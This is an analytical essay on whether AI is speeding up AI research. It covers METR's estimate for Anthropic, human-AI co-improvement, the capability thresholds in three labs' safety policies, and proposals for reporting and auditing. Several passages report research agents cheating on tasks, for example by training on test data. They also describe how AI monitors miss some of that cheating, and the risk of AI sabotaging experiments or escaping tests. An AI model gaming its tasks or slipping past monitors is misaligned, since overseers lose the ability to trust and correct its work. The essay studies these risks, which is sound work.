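METR examined the causes more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company with access to internal data. They held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

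The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

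METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it, which affects how METR's conclusion compares with Anthropic's. At that share, AI alone would have made Anthropic's pace 1.8 times as fast if the overall pace has doubled, 2.6 times as fast if it has tripled, and 1.24 times as fast if it has risen by only 30%.

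In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

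On these numbers, Anthropic and METR barely disagree, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible in practice and far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. So Anthropic's August statement is weak evidence that AI had not doubled the pace, and METR's report is weak evidence that it had.

The published estimates have been rising, but progress has not necessarily kept accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's blog post about METR's findings, reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The documentation for a later model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Thezvi writes that, counting only the public models, one could argue that there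 was one jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress.

METR also thinks its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may have improved more on those than on other tasks. The shadow evaluations make this a serious concern, because the agents in them were good at exactly the parts of research that are easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But the pace could increase further if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but it isn't confident about that either.

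Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes in full, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, that AI is speeding up the company's research, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

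### Why faster work brings a smaller gain overall

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, people using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

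These reports are poor evidence. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and pointed to past research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers.

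But even if the reported speed-ups are accurate, they could be much higher than the speed-up of the whole company. In the following invented example, a project used to take 100 days, and AI has sped up some of its stages.

| Stage | Days before | Speed-up | Days now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | 5 | none | 5 |
| Designing the experiments | 10 | 1.5 times | 6.7 |
| Writing the code | 35 | 8 times | 4.4 |
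| Running the experiments | 30 | none | 30 |
| Analysing the results | 15 | 3 times | 5 |
| Deciding what to adopt | 5 | none | 5 |
| **Whole project** | **100** | **1.8 times** | **56** |

A researcher who thinks mainly of the coding will say that AI has made the work eight times as fast. One who counts all the hours people spend on the project will say 2.7 times, because AI has cut 70 days of human work to 26. Both are right about what they measured, but the project also needs 30 days of computer time, which hasn't changed, so the laboratory gets its result only 1.8 times as fast.

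The example also shows why the next improvement in coding might disappoint. If coding became twice as fast again, the project would go from 1.8 to about 1.9 times its original speed. If the experiments took half as long, it would reach 2.4 times. Better coding agents can't halve the experiment time unless they also make the experiments more efficient or the laboratory gets more chips.

A laboratory can use its researchers' spare time to start more projects, but something else may then run short. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, and computing power may also become a tighter limit. At Anthropic, staff with capable models now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and extra ideas don't help much if nobody has time to find out which are good.

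The overall pace of progress can also understate how much faster research has become. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them, and AI help with research does not directly speed up that part. Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index, five from larger training runs and five from better methods. If research on methods became three times as fast while training runs grew at the old pace, the models would gain 5 + 15 = 20 points a year, twice as many as before. METR's estimate of a twofold pace is therefore compatible with a larger speed-up in research, but a speed-up near 12-fold would fit only if research on methods accounted for very little of the progress.

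### Applying the four tests

No company has reported an AI system that carries out the whole cycle of AI improvement alone, so the strictest test for an intelligence explosion has not been met. The loosest test has been met, since few people would deny that better models now help to build their successors.

Whether AI does most of the work depends on what counts as work. It clearly does at these two companies if work is measured by lines of code or hours of activity. Claude leads about a quarter of the work by Anthropic's index, so people are still more closely involved in the rest. Nobody has measured how much people and AI each contribute to the final gain, but the shadow evaluations suggest that much of that gain would be lost without people. I think the majority test is not met if it concerns contribution, though testing today's newest models might change that.

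The growth test is the hardest to apply. Doubling the pace of progress is a large change for any company, but it is well short of fitting several years of progress into one year. The pace has also doubled only once so far, at a company that has not held its staff and chips constant. The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues and Naam's lower estimate both suggest that feedback alone would not sustain the acceleration.

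| Test | Evidence in favour | Evidence against | Verdict for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the work | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | None of that work is fully autonomous, and people choose the problems | Not met |
| AI does most of the work | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, and OpenAI's agents run for longer than its people work | People direct most tasks closely, and agents working alone failed on two open research questions | Met by volume of work, probably not by contribution |
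| Growth accelerates enough | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and AI is probably the main reason | The estimate is very uncertain, and nobody has shown that the acceleration would continue without growing inputs | Faster progress, but no demonstrated explosion |
| Any feedback counts | AI systems write code and run experiments for the models that replace them | The size of the effect is uncertain, but not its existence | Met |

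## Co-improvement as a chosen alternative to self-improvement

Leading AI companies are handing over more and more of their research to AI. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI research group FAIR, argue that developers should build AI systems that are good at doing research with people rather than systems that can do it without them.

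### What Weston and Foerster propose

Weston and Foerster describe self-improvement as an effort to take people out of the process as quickly as possible. In co-improvement, people build the first system and then keep working with it on further improvements. People help the AI become more capable, and the AI adds to what people know and can do.

People and AI would share every stage of research: choosing problems, building benchmarks, thinking of methods, designing and running experiments, and working out what went wrong. They would also jointly develop safety methods and the values a model should follow. Weston and Foerster accept that AI already helps with code and writing, but they see this as a by-product of general progress. AI became good at coding because developers put a great deal of effort into it, and Weston and Foerster expect similar effort to make AI good at research collaboration.

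Weston and Foerster call the result of co-improvement "co-superintelligence", meaning that AI helps people reach abilities beyond their present ones. The term doesn't imply that people will keep up with AI, which they expect to surpass humans by a large margin on every measured task.

Their argument for speed starts from past breakthroughs, which often combined new data with a new method, as when the neural network AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. Researchers found such combinations only after many dead ends, and a partner with different strengths should shorten the search. AI is also not yet mature enough to do the whole job alone.

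Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement is safer because people who take part in every step have more chances to notice a problem and change direction. A fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal without anyone correcting it. They also hope that joint research will solve safety problems directly. For instance, an AI system with superhuman skill in the theory of machine learning might help people build AI that is provably safe.

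However, proponents of co-improvement expect it, if it succeeds, to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself, just as self-improvement would. They think co-improvement would get there faster. It could count as an intelligence explosion if the term is defined by growth, but if the term requires autonomy, the explosion could start only after co-improvement had produced such a system. *From AGI to ASI* is closer to the definition based on autonomy, since it describes today's improvement loops, which still involve people, as weak.

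Weston and Foerster also write that people should always be "a necessary, but maximally augmented" part of decision-making. This is hard to reconcile with the expected ending, because a system that can improve itself doesn't need people to improve it.

### When a team beats its better member

Co-improvement is the faster route only while people and AI together do better research than AI alone. Most of the evidence on such teams comes from other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Teams of people and AI did much better than people alone, but worse, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone.

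The results in the review depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, working with the AI improved on their results alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
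| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it. If AI research works the same way, co-improvement would lose its speed advantage about when AI became better at it than the researchers.

Studies of newer AI show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work.

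These experiments don't closely resemble the work of a research laboratory. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. In AI research, people and AI handle different parts of a task. Teams that worked this way did better in the 2026 data, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

Most participants also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 review. Teams tended to beat their better member, human or AI, when the AI explained its advice and people later found out whether the advice was right. They tended to do worse when people got explanations without that feedback. Researchers eventually see how their experiments turn out, so a practised research team might do better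 than these averages.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason why human–AI teams fall short. People often treat an AI's advice as independent evidence when it rests on facts they already know. Suppose a researcher thinks a method is as likely to work as not, then sees a test result that puts the odds at 3 to 1 in its favour. An AI system recommends the method based on the same result. If she treats the recommendation as new evidence, she counts the result twice and gets odds of 9 to 1, which makes her 90% confident when she should be 75% confident.

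In this model, a human-AI team does best when its members know different things and the AI is capable, but not too capable. When their knowledge overlaps heavily, the team is never the best choice. An AI that has read the same papers as the researchers it advises could easily overlap with them that much. If people never get better at using AI, AI alone eventually does best in every case.

### How a better AI can lower a team's output

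A team can also perform worse because its AI gets better. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who sets up projects, lets an AI attempt them and reviews the results. Longer reviews catch more errors but leave time for fewer projects. A worker who overestimates the AI spends too little time on review.

In the following example, the worker has 100 hours and each project takes an hour to set up. If the AI's output is wrong, a review of t hours fixes it with probability 1 − e⁻ᵗ, so a one-hour review fixes about 63% of errors. The worker chooses the review time that would give the most successes if her beliefs about the AI were correct.

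| AI's real success rate | Rate the worker believes | Review per project | Projects | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.15 hours | 47 | 32 |
| 10% | 28% | 0.65 hours | 61 | 32 |
| 20% | 50% | none | 100 | 20 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.81 hours | 55 | 36 |

In both the second and third rows, the worker overrates the AI's scaling by the same factor. When the AI's real success rate doubles, she stops reviewing and her successes fall from 32 to 20. If her beliefs had been accurate, the same AI would have raised her successes to 36.

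If the AI succeeded half the time, the worker would be right to stop reviewing. She would then only set up projects, and could have at most 100 successes in 100 hours. But in the model, a failed project only wastes time. In AI research, an unnoticed error can spoil later work, so reviewing would be worthwhile for longer than the model implies.

### What people add to automated research

Weston has since tested part of his proposal with colleagues at Meta. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build benchmarks for other research agents, with varying amounts of human direction. A useful benchmark has to be hard, so lower scores are better if AI judges find the tasks valid. The table gives results for a benchmark about whether authors' replies to reviewers resolve the reviewers' criticisms, except that the agent without direction chose its own subject.

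| Human direction | Score of the agent's own model | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 98 |
| One sentence | 84 | 83 |
| Detailed plan and chosen sources | 44 | 66 |

Detailed direction made a large difference, and a single sentence of direction made a much smaller one. In another run, after the agent had stopped making progress, three specific instructions from a person brought its model's score down to 64, compared with 88 in a copy of the run that continued without help.

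These are small tests, with ten tasks in each benchmark and only one run without direction. The people also supplied source material, so the results don't reflect their advice alone. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve, but for now they support Weston and Foerster's view that people speed up some research, at least when they give specific guidance.

Other projects found that human guidance helped less. *PaperClaw* (2026), which describes a system that writes research papers, reports that a run with human guidance and a fully autonomous one both scored 7.0, though on different topics. An autonomous run that had stalled before producing any results scored only 3.0, so guidance seems to help mainly when the agents get stuck. In *RSI-Master* (2026), an expert's advice raised a stalled model's score on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems from 23.3% to 26.7%,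 a gain of one correct answer, while the score of a run without advice did not change.

*Pando* (2026) includes a log of all 22 human inputs to a research agent over 25.5 hours. None pointed the agent to any of its nine breakthroughs. In the most useful one, a human told the agent to try radical approaches when it was making only small changes, and the agent then found the successful approach on its own.

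A laboratory might not need a person for that kind of help. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a system that stores one researcher's taste and answers the agents' questions about what to try next. If such systems worked well, research would still depend on human judgment, but the researcher would not need to be present. *Atria Dawn* (2026) gives a reason to keep several people involved. Agents with the same assumptions may share the same blind spots, so adding more of them produces more attempts without a wider range of ideas.

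### Steering more work than people can read

The argument for safety assumes people understand the research well enough to change its direction. Understanding it that well becomes difficult when agents produce far more than anyone can read. Li and colleagues collected 169 records of research agents cheating on their tasks, for example by training a model on the test data. The median record is over a million characters long and contains 264 commands, only one of which is part of the cheating. Ordinary prose of that length would take about 12 hours to read.

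People therefore have to rely on other AI systems to do most of the reading. Claude Opus 5, the best of the eight models tested, found an average of 73% of the commands that involved cheating, and about 30% of the commands it flagged were false positives. The researchers had planted the cheating in 128 of the records because agents rarely cheated when told not to, so the test shows how easily cheating can escape notice but not how often it happens.

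Reading a small sample can still reveal common problems. If 5% of results share a fault, a person who reads 60 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing it. If the fault affects one result in 1,000, the chance is only about 6%. People could use samples to keep the general quality of research high and still miss a rare but dangerous change. They can also direct the research by setting goals and tests, but agents that cheat on the tests weaken that control.

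Reliable AI also creates a problem because reviewers who almost never find an error tend to stop looking carefully. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping a person "ceremonially" in the loop, such as someone who signs off on every training run without reading the plans.

Weston and Foerster propose making AI better at working with people, including by helping them find flaws in its own designs. Li and colleagues have begun training for this with simulated users, who clarify requests, change their minds and point out mistakes. After training, the larger of their two models solved 51% of coding problems spread over several messages, up from 37%. But the simulated users had private access to the correct solutions. Researchers working on an open problem don't, so an agent also has to cope with a partner who is wrong without knowing it.

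### Whether competition would remove people

Soon after the proposal appeared, Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement, called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 437*). He wondered whether Weston and Foerster were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist".

Weston and Foerster's best answer to competition is their claim that people make research faster. As long as that is true, a laboratory that removes people falls behind. But Weston and Foerster also expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, so this protection may not last. If it ends, their case depends on persuading AI developers that people should remain part of important decisions.

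How much keeping people involved slows research would then matter a great deal. A laboratory that works 10% more slowly than an otherwise equal rival falls about five weeks behind in a year. At half the rival's speed, it falls six months behind. Investors and managers might accept the smaller delay for the sake of safety, but few companies would accept the larger one. If research accelerates, even a short delay could mean a large gap in capability.

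People could put off this choice by getting better at their part of the work. In Amin and colleagues' model, if people learn to use AI's advice well, AI has to become more capable before it outperforms the human-AI team on its own. Li and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to delegate judging which problems are worth solving. These answers to Clark are stronger than appealing to developers' values, because they give companies a reason to keep people involved even under competition.

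But working with AI can also make people worse at research. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that collaboration can improve or worsen the conditions for its own success. Suppose a team's score with AI falls from 80 to 75 over a few years, while its members' score without AI falls from 60 to 50. The benefit of AI appears to have grown from 20 points to 25, even though the team does worse. A laboratory that wants co-improvement therefore has to check whether its people are improving.

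### Needed and retained people

People can take part in AI research because it would go more slowly without them. Even if the research would go at least as fast without them, a laboratory might choose to keep them for safety, to comply with a law, or because it believes people should decide.

Comparing a human-AI team with the AI alone shows whether people are needed or are retained by choice. Removing people from the bird task would have cut accuracy from 90% to 73%, so they were needed. Removing them from the hotel task would have raised accuracy from 69% to 73%, so keeping them would have been a choice. The same researcher can be needed for one part of her work and retained by choice for another, for example if the laboratory needs her ideas but could do without her approval of each training run.

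The difference matters for how research could accelerate. Two laboratories might each make one improvement a month. The first depends on its researchers' ideas, and its AI systems alone would need three months for each improvement. At the second, AI systems finish the work in 10 days and a committee spends 20 days reviewing it. Without people, the first laboratory would slow to a third of its speed, while the second would triple its speed.

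People who are involved because AI cannot do their part limit growth until AI learns to do it or finds a way around it, which may happen gradually. If people are instead kept involved by choice, that limit can end on the day managers or lawmakers change a rule. A laboratory with a long compulsory review may therefore show little acceleration but be able to speed up suddenly, which anyone judging it only by its past growth would miss.

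Whether progress can accelerate also depends on how the people kept in the process do their job. Suppose reviewers can read 100 results a week. If the laboratory uses only results they have read, it uses 100 a week whether its AI systems produce 200 or 20,000, and progress can accelerate only if the results get better. If the laboratory instead uses everything unless the reviewers find a fault in a sample of 100, progress can speed up as output grows, but the share they read falls from half to 0.5% as output rises from 200 to 20,000.

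Co-improvement could ease this trade-off if AI increased how much work people can judge, and how well they judge it, as fast as output grew. This is a version of Engelbart's hope of improving people along with their tools. Growth models that assume a fixed amount of human labour in research would then understate what people could contribute. No laboratory has yet published a measurement of whether its researchers' judgment is improving nearly that fast.

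While people are needed, co-improvement is the first phase of whatever follows, and it may already be accelerating. Once AI could carry on alone, keeping people involved would make co-improvement a slower form of the same process, unless their reviews took no time. Weston and Foerster call people "always a necessary" part of decision-making, which makes sense at that stage as a commitment to retain them. This commitment would prevent an explosion only if those people also used their authority to slow the pace, but Weston and Foerster recommend co-improvement partly because they expect it to be faster.

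## How safety policies separate faster research from automated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that names levels of AI capability at which the company should take further precautions. All three policies cover AI systems that help build better AI, but some of their thresholds concern how fast AI progresses, while others concern whether AI could replace researchers. Humans and AI systems improving AI together can therefore cross a threshold at one company without crossing the equivalent one at another.

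### What each threshold tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has used both tests at different times. The October 2024 version, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, set a threshold that a model could cross either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. Anthropic measured progress by effective training compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. To count as a dramatic acceleration, the effective compute of the world's most capable model would have to grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic put average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the required increase was roughly 1,000-fold.

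According to its log of policy changes, Anthropic made the two conditions separate levels in March 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level for entry-level research. But it wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that the model had reached this level, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The system card (the report that accompanies a release) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, included a staff survey on whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher.

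Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues quote the new threshold, which concerns AI that could compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The threshold doesn't require AI to replace anyone. Some readers thought it meant that researchers would be twice as productive, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The log lists no change to this threshold in the two later versions, the last from May 2026.

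OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, called High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. This threshold tests for acceleration more than replacement, because the researchers stay and get more done, although it measures the help they receive rather than the resulting progress.

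A model reaches the Critical level if it could fully automate AI research, and either of two signs is enough. One is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The other is a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The framework's example is an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, two early reasoning models, in about four weeks.

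Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for faster research and automated research. In version 3.0, from September 2025, one level covers AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

The precautions differ too. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to deploy the model. Google DeepMind recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to publishing Risk Reports, with some redactions, and aims to have independent experts review them. It says it can also pause development when the policy doesn't require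 it.

### One laboratory under three policies

A hypothetical laboratory gained 10 points a year on a capability index between 2018 and 2024 and now gains 30. The whole increase comes from the help of AI systems, which write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. People still choose every research direction, because the AI systems do it badly.

| Threshold | What it tests | Does the laboratory cross it? |
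|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Either replacement of an entry-level researcher or doubled progress | Yes |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Doubled progress | Yes |
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to a skilled assistant for every researcher | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI, Critical | Either a superhuman AI scientist or fivefold progress | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Substantially faster progress | Probably, though the level has no number |
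| Google DeepMind, automation | Replacement of a whole research team | No |

The laboratory might pass both parts of Anthropic's 2024 test. Entry-level researchers often work on questions that someone else has chosen, so AI could fully automate their jobs while senior staff still chose the research directions. Replacing junior researchers is therefore a much weaker condition than full autonomy.

Under OpenAI's policy, the laboratory would fall between the High and Critical thresholds. High is equivalent to giving each researcher an assistant. That would roughly double the staff, which would be unlikely to triple progress, so the laboratory's AI systems must be giving more help than High requires. At triple speed, a generation of models that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take almost seven weeks, while the Critical threshold is four weeks. If progress became five times as fast for several months,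 the laboratory would reach Critical even if people still chose every direction, and OpenAI would treat joint improvement as evidence of fully automated research.

The reason people choose the directions also matters, because the automation thresholds concern what AI can do, not what a company lets it do. If the laboratory kept people in that role for safety, even though its AI systems could choose directions just as well, it could cross Google DeepMind's automation level, and perhaps OpenAI's Critical threshold, without changing how it works.

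Anthropic's clarification in April could reverse the result for a laboratory whose researchers have become three times as productive. If 8 of its original 10 points a year came from larger training runs and 2 from better methods, tripling the speed of research on methods would raise its yearly gain to 8 + 6 = 14 points. Its progress would be only 1.4 times as fast, well below the threshold. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is close to the threshold, but METR used a more recent baseline than 2018 to 2024.

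The choice of baseline can make a large difference. If people had invented a method that raised the laboratory's pace from 10 points a year to 15, AI help would only have to raise it by a third to reach 20. The laboratory would then make two years of the old progress in one, but AI would have supplied only half of the increase, so a company could reasonably dispute whether AI had doubled the pace.

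The opposite can happen at a laboratory where AI does all the research. If a long safety review holds progress to the old pace, the laboratory crosses Google DeepMind's automation level and could cross OpenAI's Critical threshold. But it doesn't cross a threshold for doubled progress unless the assessment considers how fast progress would be without the review.

### An explosion defined by speed

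*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, defines an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of advances into months or less. The more than 20 researchers who wrote it include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

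This definition requires AI to drive the acceleration, which excludes a rise that comes only from hiring people or buying chips. It doesn't require full automation, so people can still contribute. Clark also co-wrote the Anthropic essay that defines recursive self-improvement as fully autonomous. The two definitions are consistent, but the requirement of full autonomy applies only to recursive self-improvement, not to an intelligence explosion.

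Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that earlier technologies also contributed to their own improvement. They suggest that AI may differ in how much it contributes to the next generation, because as AI replaces people in more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the work.

Their strongest numbers nevertheless concern fully automated research. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They also calculate that progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. This calculation uses estimates of r, the returns to research, between 1.2 and 1.9, and assumes that r stays that high and nothing else slows progress.

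The evidence for an explosion before full automation is weaker. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and colleagues in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes the slowdown from tasks that humans still do. But they acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. Their evidence therefore doesn't show that an explosion driven by humans and AI together is likely, although their definition allows one.

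It isn't clear whether the laboratory with tripled progress meets the definition. It makes two years of progress at the old rate in eight months, so it literally compresses years into months. But the paper also requires a "dramatic" acceleration, a qualitative change from the fast but fairly steady progress of recent years. It gives no minimum speed, so a regulator who adopted the definition would have to choose one.

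### Reporting, auditors and limits on pace

Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to have advance warning of an intelligence explosion. They argue that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or don't specify what to measure. For example, California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but it doesn't require them to include any figures.

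They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report three kinds of information to officials and outside auditors. To judge how likely an explosion is, officials would need to know what holds research back and how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. To notice that one has begun, they would need to know what fraction of research contributions comes from AI and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. To judge whether people are losing control, they would need to know how companies supervise AI systems, where AI takes part in important research decisions, and what has gone wrong.

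The paper also proposes independent evaluation of AI systems before a company uses them internally, and auditors who work inside the companies. It compares this with how American regulators oversee nuclear power and banks. The strongest requirements would apply to companies whose AI systems are the best at AI research, or good enough at it to pass a meaningful threshold, which the paper doesn't specify. An auditor inside the laboratory whose progress tripled could ask to see how it chooses research directions, and find out whether people make those choices or merely approve what AI suggests.

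Another option is to limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper from a research organisation on AI policy, calls this a "speed limit on capabilities growth". If the limit were 20 points a year, the laboratory that gains 30 would reach it after eight months and have to wait four more, even though people had chosen every research direction. A company could also stay under the limit while making much faster progress on abilities that the index leaves out.

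Other proposals depend more on automation than on speed. The paper recommends considering robust monitoring of automated research, ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre, and networks cut off from the outside world for some evaluations and AI researchers. These measures would matter even in the slow laboratory where AI does all the research, because AI systems can sabotage an experiment or escape from a test at any pace.

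Chan, Winter and colleagues present these as options to weigh. They warn that slower progress has downsides and that governments could abuse the powers these options would give them. A badly written rule, for example, might let a government slow every company except the one it favours.

### What developers could disclose

Chan and colleagues had already proposed 14 measures in March 2026. Some track progress, some track how much of the research AI does, and others track whether people can still oversee it. No single measure detects joint acceleration reliably, but together they could distinguish the laboratory whose progress tripled from the slow one where AI does all the research. The readings in this table are inferences from how the measures work.

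| Measure | Tripled progress, people direct | Old pace, AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a given performance | Falls much faster | Falls as before |
| Staff reports of productivity | Large gains | Few researchers left to ask |
| Number of researchers | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Researchers' time | Moves from coding to directing AI | Goes almost entirely to review |
| AI's role in important decisions | Limited | Large |
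| Teams with and without people | People and AI together do best | AI alone does as well |

The top row is the most direct measure of acceleration, because it tracks progress whoever does the work. Chan and colleagues define it as the percentage by which the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls in a year. If that requirement goes from halving once a year to halving three times a year, the pace has tripled, but the measure rises only from 50% to 87.5%. The measure also can't show whether AI caused the improvement, and some algorithms appear more efficient only because companies use them in larger training runs.

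Staff surveys can also detect joint acceleration, since researchers can report how much AI speeds up each task while they keep doing the rest of the work. But people may overestimate how much new tools help, or get used to them and stop noticing the benefit. They may also leave out a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

Tracking falls in the number of researchers would detect AI replacing them, but not AI speeding up their work. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a company might hire more researchers while AI makes research much faster. The share of computing power used to run AI for internal work could rise in either case, as could the share of spending that goes to computing power, so neither measure distinguishes faster research from automated research.

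Lists of what AI systems may do without approval show how much authority a company has handed over, but they describe rules rather than practice. Comparing AI alone with a team of people and AI is more informative because it shows whether people are still needed. This comparison is expensive, and its result depends on the tasks, the people's skill and how the team works.

Five of the measures concern oversight more than speed or replacement. They include tests of whether a company's safeguards catch an AI system told to sabotage research, and records of faults that reviewers miss. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the sabotage tests focus on automated safeguards and not on whether the people involved understand the research. A laboratory could do well on these tests even if its staff no longer understood why its methods work.

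Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures only record automation that has already happened. They describe a laboratory, much like the one with tripled progress, where AI does nearly everything but people still set the research direction. Automating that last task could greatly speed up progress but barely change the measures, since that task might take up very little of anyone's time.

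The measures also lack limits. *Comprehension Audits* notes that Chan and colleagues set no clear point at which automation becomes excessive. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on productivity, its ability to intervene and AI's role in development, but it hasn't proposed values that would trigger limits. It has a threshold for doubled progress, but outsiders can't compare the published figures with a number that would require it to act.

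### Late warnings and false alarms

A threshold for autonomy can be reached too late, because faster research can be dangerous while people are still involved. Chan, Winter and colleagues give the example of AI that helps to design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people still have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. If AI makes the design work three times as fast, defenders have less time to produce and deliver vaccines, whether or not people chose which research to do. If a government needs three years to prepare, a laboratory working at triple speed will have made nine years' worth of progress at the old pace by then.

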